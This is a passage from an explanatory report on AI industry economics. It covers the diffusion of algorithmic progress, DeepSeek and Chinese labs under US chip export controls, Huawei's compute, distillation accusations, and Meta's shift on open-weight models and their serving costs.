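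Nobody outside the labs knows how long such secrets last. They can spread when researchers change employers or when competitors study a released model's answers. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which would be hard to explain if important methods stayed secret for years.

### Do small labs catch up?

A nine-month lag doesn't show how much worse a lab's model is. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models built on small budgets will approach the performance of the best because of the diminishing returns in the scaling laws. It concludes that even a company whose compute grows much faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage.

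With an exponent of 0.05, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error 12 per cent further above the scaling law's floor than the leader's. If both labs' effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the gap between their errors shrinks by 15 per cent a year and halves in a little over four years. A leader that grows faster can widen the gap for a while, but the gap can never exceed the follower's distance from the floor, which shrinks as the follower improves.

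This argument holds only if small differences in error mean small differences in what models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson offer some evidence for this from benchmarks, but the connection looks weak in Kaplan's figures. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
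|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The first two models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than ten points, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Fable 5.1 gained almost as much over Fable 5 as Fable 5.2 gained over Fable 5.1, though its loss fell less than a fifth as much. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, but scores 137 to o3's 149. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

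A lower loss doesn't guarantee a matching gain in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in capability. Diminishing returns in pretraining are therefore weak evidence that small labs will catch up overall. Small labs might catch up if reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns, but the scaling laws behind *Meek Models* don't cover reinforcement learning.

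Another paper from an overlapping group gives a reason to think small labs gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. These experiments explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations from the literature explained less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining improvement came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, on which current language models are based. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and at the scale of frontier models the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

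*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their work, mentions another large gain. Developers used the wrong balance between model size and training data until 2022, and correcting it made training much more efficient.

If many new methods are like the Transformer, whose efficiency gains grow with scale, the lag calculation understates how far behind the follower is. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods were 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at 3 × 10^25 FLOP but only 2.5 times as efficient at 10^25. A follower with a third of the leader's compute would learn the same methods but gain less from them. The Transformer is an extreme case, though, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale.

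How much this matters depends on the size of the compute gap. A company with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute still trains large models and should get most of the benefit. A university with a thousandth as much would trail by more than two years even under the simple formula, and by more if the newest methods give little benefit at its scale.

### When AI does the research

Labs increasingly use their own models to look for better methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company was adding to its systems. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000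 of compute.

That is $22.50 an hour, far less than a lab pays a researcher. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, it shows how a lab can use chips to do research labour. Exceptional staff could once make up for some of a small lab's lack of compute, but that advantage shrinks if a competitor can run thousands of capable agents.

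The agents also need chips for their experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making engineering work at the leading labs about 1.6 times as fast, but was making overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of the work, and researchers still had to wait for experiments that used scarce compute. As engineering gets faster, progress depends more on how many experiments a lab can run.

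A possible exception is that better methods could speed up the search for still better ones so much that progress accelerates without new chips. Davidson describes a common way to estimate whether this would happen.

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is high enough, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Methods that work best at large scale inflate the estimate, because labs have been enlarging their training runs while they measured their progress. Davidson guesses that the error is small, since labs probably measure every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. Even if r is high, a lab with more chips would start with more AI researchers, and its lead could grow quickly.

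Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how far this has gone. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

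In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October account is better evidence because it is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement about a product he has reason to promote. However, he spoke several weeks later, and a speed-up could have begun in the meantime.

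Compute is valuable on either account. In October, Google DeepMind said that more compute had helped produce a better model, and the AI researchers that Kavukcuoglu described run on Google's chips. Those researchers could reduce the advantage of having many chips if they found methods that needed far less compute. A lab with few chips would benefit only once it learned those methods, and Anthropic removed this kind of information from METR's report.

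## DeepSeek, Moonshot and China's labs under chip controls

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone could download the two models, and on many tests they did about as well as models OpenAI had released in 2024. The United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, so many people took DeepSeek's results as proof that good methods could make up for a lack of compute.

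### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training.

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed hourly rent for an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the work took about 57 days.

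The model's size and the amount of training text provide a check on these hours. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is ordinary, so the figure is believable. The run used about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

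DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000 for turning V3 into R1, again counting only chip-hours. American security agencies have since said that the $5.6 million also excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

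The $5.6 million is the same kind of cost as the $140 million to $200 million it would take to rent the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Many commentators instead compared it with American labs' total yearly spending.

### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and for each token the model picks eight of them to run alongside one that always runs. It therefore uses only 5.5 per cent of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need 18 times as many calculations per token, but it would probably be somewhat better, so the true saving in computation is smaller. All 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory.

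DeepSeek also compressed the working record a model keeps of the text it is processing. For each token, V3 stores 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers.

576 × 61 × 2 = about 70 kilobytes per token

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from the same year, stores about 516 kilobytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the same chips can serve more people at once with V3.

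The third saving came from doing most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, when most developers used 16-bit. 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the chip can process them twice as fast, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the model. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In its tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of a 16-bit run.

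Chinese labs have kept looking for savings of this kind. A model normally compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says Chinese labs cut this work by an order of magnitude by having models focus on the most relevant tokens. He thinks they looked for such methods because they had too few chips.

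### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors reasoned that if labs needed less compute for each model, they would buy fewer chips.

Greater efficiency would reduce demand for chips only if the amount of AI work stayed the same. If a lab halves the compute needed for an answer and its customers then ask for three times as many answers, it needs 50 per cent more chips. Lower prices did encourage more use. Models like R1 also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each answer takes more compute. The labs put their savings into larger runs and more experiments. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and had tripled by the quarter that ended in October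 2026.

DeepSeek's V3 was less of a surprise than the market's reaction suggested. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that week that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that it cost about as much as expected given the usual fall in prices. Amodei was defending his own company's spending, but Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, which supports his claim.

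### Two labs short of chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* covers leaked remarks in which Liang again discussed DeepSeek's computing resources.

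Moonshot, a Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that the lab soon stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have the compute to serve them. Later that month, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the next model would be significantly larger and that Moonshot was looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips.

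How far behind these labs are depends on the measure. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by seven months on average since 2023. Brookings puts the lag at "several months or more". Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report in which Anthropic's top model led DeepSeek's by only 2.7 per cent. Models with similar scores can differ more on hard tasks. A company that measures AI use told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well, but that American models are still better at the most complex ones. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

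### Four years of export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export chips to China if they were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. The rule also covered chips made with American technology in foreign factories such as TSMC's. It stopped Nvidia from selling the H100 in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek put a lot of engineering work into keeping its H800s busy while they waited for data from one another.

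A year later the department dropped the link-speed test and limited chips by computing performance alone, which stopped sales of the H800 too. Nvidia then made the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, making it poor for training but quite good for inference. The American government blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

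In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would provide 1.7 times the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

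Nvidia has hardly benefited from the change. Tom's Hardware reports that American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the H200s only inside China, while Beijing told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. A company that obeyed both could not use the chips anywhere. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Bernstein analysts expect its share of that market to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent.

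None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimated that China would rent foreign computing power equivalent to 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In early November, Moonshot was trying to rent from European neoclouds, according to Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026).

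A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close this route by requiring a licence before overseas data centres can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

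Suppose each new Kimi model is seven months behind the frontier when it comes out. If Moonshot releases one every six months, the newest Kimi is ten months behind on average, because it falls up to six months further behind before Moonshot replaces it. With a release every year, the average rises to 13 months. Moonshot wants to win over customers and officials, which gives it a reason to make the rule sound harmful, but the pause in July suggests that its shortage is real.

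The rule may already have freed some chips for other customers. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, though the fall could have other causes.

### Horinger and Huawei's chips

If Chinese labs can't rent compute abroad, they will depend mostly on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate what Huawei has installed at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

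Cottier and Bye used the number, size and type of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and so how much power its computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the towers showed which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation. They estimated that the three working buildings held 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

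105,000 × 0.76 H100e = about 80,000 H100e

The older chips bring the total to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has 1.1 million, so the total is about 7 per cent of that. Even all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, some 907,000, would provide only about 690,000 H100e.

Huawei's computing power is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. An American data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips costs $44 billion per gigawatt, or about $37,000 per H100e, and gets roughly two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

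Yet 81,000 H100e is enough to train a frontier model. If all of them ran together at a third of their rated speed, they would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 43 days. But Horinger has many users, and Huawei's chips are harder to train on. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China examines whether that claim is plausible.

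TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that a 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so DeepSeek would gain some 78,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has now. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

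*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Export controls keep Huawei from buying the best manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China supplied that year, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Its main hope of making much faster chips on older equipment is to stack circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

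*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States. But in his August interview, Patel put China's share of new AI compute at less than 10 per cent, which would be under 3 of the 30 gigawatts he expects the world to add in 2026. Chinese companies are mostly short of chips rather than buildings or electricity, unlike xAI in Memphis, which had chips and had to find electricity for them.

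### How the labs stay close

A lag of seven months needs less explaining than it seems to. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimated in 2025 that export controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. Chinese companies would then have had less compute by a factor of

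4 × 1.6 = 6.4

If training compute grows fourfold a year everywhere, and methods improve sixfold and spread at once, a lab with 6.4 times less compute is behind by

ln 6.4 / ln 24 = 0.58 years

or seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. Without the controls, the factor would be 4 and the lag a little over five months. On these figures the controls had cost Chinese labs only about two months by 2025. That may be too low, because companies that can't buy good chips also spend less. But capital is scarce in its own right. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

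The match between the two figures is partly luck, and the calculation assumes that new methods reach Chinese labs immediately. Some do, through published research, and others originate in China. DeepSeek's savings are publicly documented, and anyone can check them in the downloaded models. But American labs can use them too, so the savings explain why Chinese models are cheap better than they explain why those models are close to the frontier.

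Rented chips help explain why the Chinese labs have had more compute than China's own production would account for. The 1 million H100e of foreign capacity in 2026 is more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by that spring. Moonshot's forecast about its releases also makes sense only if a large part of its work runs abroad.

The American government prefers another explanation, distillation, or training a model on a more capable model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale early in 2026, and the White House made the same accusation in April, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of the labs' strategy, "not merely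 a supplement". China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

The quantities are too small to support the strongest version of this charge, that copied answers replaced pretraining. Just Security reports Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese labs. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that would be about 160 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Copied answers could still have replaced much of the later training, where a small number of good examples of reasoning or programming can improve a model substantially. This stage now accounts for much of the difference between models.

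Recent delays suggest that distillation matters. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times quotes a source who blames the delay partly on better safeguards at the American labs, and who thinks the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size.

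Efficient methods and rented chips probably account for most of the labs' position, with distillation helping them keep up in reasoning and programming. The next year may not show how much each factor matters, because the safeguards and the chip rule took effect at about the same time, and either or both could explain a wider gap in 2027.

### A government's power and a lab's

The Commerce Department restricted Moonshot's access to chips in a way no lab could have. OpenAI or Anthropic can outbid a competitor for chips, but the competitor can go to another cloud company. A government can block access to all cloud companies with one rule, without owning or paying for any chips. *Artificial Intelligence* observes that states use this kind of power through export licences rather than prices. The United States has this power because the world's best chips depend on American designs, software and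 equipment at several steps.

The controls have worked slowly, and they have limited how many people Chinese models can serve more than how good the models are. After each rule, Chinese companies found something nearly as good, first the H800, then the H20 and then foreign data centres. Four years after the first rule, their best models were still only months behind. But in July 2026 Moonshot had to turn away customers who wanted to pay for its model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's real advantage was its total compute rather than having the best model, because a country needs a great deal of compute to use AI throughout its economy.

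Although Nvidia has the best chips and customers in China want them, the US government's conditions and the Chinese government's instructions have together shut it out of most of that very large market.

American labs have some influence over the rules. Anthropic has urged American policymakers to tighten controls on Chinese labs' compute and to stop distillation. It would gain from both, since it competes with those labs and rents the same kinds of chips. American labs can also refuse to let competitors learn from their models, which may be partly why GLM-5.5 is delayed. That power lasts only while their models are better, but Chinese labs will need chips even if they catch up.

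## Meta's Llama and the case for open models

DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models. Meta did more than any other large company to make this normal. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising, gave away a series of language models called Llama between 2023 and 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would stop a few companies from controlling AI. In April 2026 Meta kept its best model to itself, but in October it again gave away a large model.

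### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The company planned to share the weights only with researchers who applied for them, but they leaked within about a week. Llama 2, released that July, was free to download, including for businesses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals.

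Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many tests. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in which he said he expected open models to beat closed ones, just as Linux, a free operating system, had beaten companies' own versions of Unix. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's model the way it depended on Apple, whose rules limit what Meta can offer on iPhones. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* reports that he wanted Meta's models to be open "generation after generation".

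Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta held back the largest version. That summer Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics chip, as Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model*. When Muse Spark 1.3 appeared in early September, Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about the new one, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta released the weights of 1.2 six weeks later and announced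 them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but it already had a better model whose weights were not available.

### Why an advertising company gave models away

Meta reported that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama took 30.8 million H100-hours. At $2.10 an hour, a typical rental price that year, that comes to about $65 million. Meta earned that much from advertising every three and a half hours. Experiments and salaries cost much more, but Meta needed models for its own apps anyway, and letting other people copy one added almost nothing to the cost.

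Meta lost no sales by giving Llama away, because it didn't sell access to its models. OpenAI did sell access, so a free alternative hurt it. Companies often give away something that protects or enlarges their main business. For example, Google gives Android to phone makers, and Android phones bring people to Google's search engine. If many companies offered good models cheaply, none of them could charge Meta much or tell it what to build.

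Meta had made no binding promise to keep releasing open models, and its interests changed. In July 2026 it launched the Meta Model API, which lets other companies' software use its models, alongside the model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. A free copy of a Meta model on another company's servers now competes with that service. Meta's lab had also become expensive. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it was using the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2025, which would cost $15 billion to $21 billion a year to rent, up to a tenth of Meta's advertising revenue. That sum covers a whole lab, so it isn't comparable with the $65 million, but it gives Meta more reason to look for a return.

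Llama hadn't ended Meta's reliance on its competitors' models either. Patel repeats a rumour that Meta at one point accounted for as much as 10 per cent of Anthropic's business. He thinks Meta gains far more from using Anthropic's models, for example to improve its advertising, than Anthropic earns by selling them. A company that gains this much will pay for the best model, open or not.

### Degrees of openness

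Developers use "open" for several kinds of release.

| What the developer offers | What other people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Send requests and receive answers | Claude, the first Muse Spark |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Run and modify the model within the developer's terms | Llama, Muse Spark Open |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Run, modify and sell it without asking | Muse Glimmer |
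| Weights, training code and data | Also examine how the developer made it, and repeat the training | OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2 |

Someone who has only a model's weights can run it and train it further, but can't see what text it learned from. The Open Source Initiative, which has long decided which software licences count as open source, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The initiative had said in July 2023 that Llama 2 wasn't open source, because Meta restricted how people could use it. Muse Spark Open would fail for the same reason, since Meta says its licence has "limited commercial terms".

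A restrictive licence lets the developer keep some control over its competitors, and withholding the training data makes it harder for anyone to build a successor without the developer's help.

### The case for open models

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal calculations, which closed labs rarely let outsiders do. A company can train the model further on its own documents or for a language the developer neglected.

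The developer also can't take back a model that others have downloaded. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that makes programming software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. A company that had built its product on downloaded weights would have been safe from that decision.

Open weights also make it hard to charge much more for a model than it costs to run, because any cloud company can offer the same model. Meta lists seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, and the model runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. In 2024 Zuckerberg said developers could run the largest Llama model for about half the price of a closed model such as GPT-4o.

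A more ambitious version of the argument relies on thousands of models rather than a single best one. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) proposes "judges", which measure what each model does well, and "routers", which send each request to a suitable model. A small developer could then earn money from a model that was good only at, say, contract law. Several of the paper's contributors work for Martian, a company that develops such routers. The proposal would make it easier for customers to switch, but most specialised models start from a large general one, which somebody still has to pay for.

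Zuckerberg's political argument has grown stronger since 2024. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer, he warned against letting AI itself or a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports his complaint that most other labs build AI for institutions, which would shift power away from individuals.

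It also describes how Meta would provide access. Billions of people would get free versions, and anyone who wanted more computing would bid for it in an auction. Meta would still own the computers most of those people used and would set the auction's rules.

### "We have no moat"

The most famous prediction that open models would outcompete the labs came from a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) names as Luke Sernau. In early April 2023 he circulated a memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage over competitors. SemiAnalysis published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, where Patel and Ahmad (2023) warned readers that they disagreed with it.

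Sernau cited what volunteers had done in the weeks after LLaMA leaked. By 12 March one of them had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. On 13 March Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and another programmer showed how to do that training within hours on one consumer graphics chip. A few days later LLaMA ran at a usable speed on a MacBook. Vicuna, which several universities built for $300, seemed about as good as Google's chatbot Bard. Berkeley researchers built Koala for $100, and people who compared it with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

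From this he argued that small models, improved cheaply and often, would overtake a few expensive large ones. Researchers kept leaving Google for competitors, so its secrets wouldn't last. Customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was just as good. He thought the clear winner was Meta, which could use everyone's improvements to its design.

Three years later OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning more than $100 billion a year, so he was wrong about what customers would pay for. His tests were too easy. Vicuna's makers had used GPT-4 as the judge, a method he called suspect, and short conversations reveal little about whether a model can do difficult work. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its accuracy.

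Sernau was more accurate about the spread of methods, since open models have stayed within months of the closed ones. But the volunteers could do their work for $100 because Meta, a large company, had already trained LLaMA.

### What openness leaves concentrated

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker developed that point into a general objection in their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. They accept that open models can be more transparent and can let others reuse and extend them. But they write that AI depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Someone who downloads a model gets none of its developer's computing power, data or customers. The developer may gain influence, because other people's products depend on its designs and software.

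*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) also denies that open weights are a "panacea" for democratising AI, and Marciniak warns that a choice of several models means little if they all need the same cloud or chip supplier. The strength of this objection depends on what someone wants to do with the model.

The objection is strong for training. A university or a small company can't afford a $65 million run. DeepSeek's methods brought a comparable run down to $5.6 million, but the experiments before it cost far more, and a new developer would also need to collect its own data. Nearly every strong open model comes from a large company or a lab with rich backers. Users of these models can keep the current version forever but depend on the developer for the next one, as Llama's users learned in April 2026.

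The objection is much weaker for adapting a model, because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method Sernau thought Google was neglecting. A model stores its parameters in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it.

new W = W + B × A

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. B could have 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and A the reverse, which leaves 128,000 numbers to train, or 500 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of adapting a popular model at about $100 in 2023. Adapting Muse Spark Open costs more because the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips would have enough room, and at the November 2026 rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, they cost about $1,400 a day. Many small firms can afford that, but not reinforcement learning at the labs' scale. LoRA is also better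 at changing how a model behaves than at teaching it a lot that is new.

Running one copy of an open model takes fairly little compute, but running a popular service on it takes almost as much as it would with a closed model of the same size.

### What it costs to run Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes. Meta says two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold them, which leaves about 200 gigabytes for the text the model is processing.

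Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read the parameters it needs. Each Mac reads 1.2 terabytes a second. If each token passes through one machine and then the other, the limit is

1,200 gigabytes per second ÷ 42 gigabytes per token = 29 tokens per second

That is faster than most people read, but at that speed an agent would need nearly ten hours to write a million tokens, and the real speed will be lower.

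The previous Mac Studio with that much memory cost about $9,500 in 2025, and the memory shortage has probably raised the price. Two bought at the old price and run nonstop for three years would cost $7 per million tokens before electricity. If they ran for only an hour a day, the cost would be about $170 per million tokens.

In a data centre, four B300s can hold the model and cost about $29 an hour, or $252,000 a year. If they generate 50 tokens a second for a single customer, they produce 180,000 tokens an hour, at $160 per million. But the chips spend most of their time reading parameters from memory, and each read can serve several customers at once. If a hundred customers each got 50 tokens a second, the cost would fall to $1.60 per million. The actual saving is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model like this one until there are many customers, because different requests need different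 parameters.

Large services therefore have a cost advantage over small ones even when the model is free. They also need a lot of chips. On the same assumptions, serving a million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day would keep about 93 chips busy and cost $5.8 million a year. Serving a billion people would take 93,000 chips and $5.8 billion a year, plus extra chips for busy times of day.

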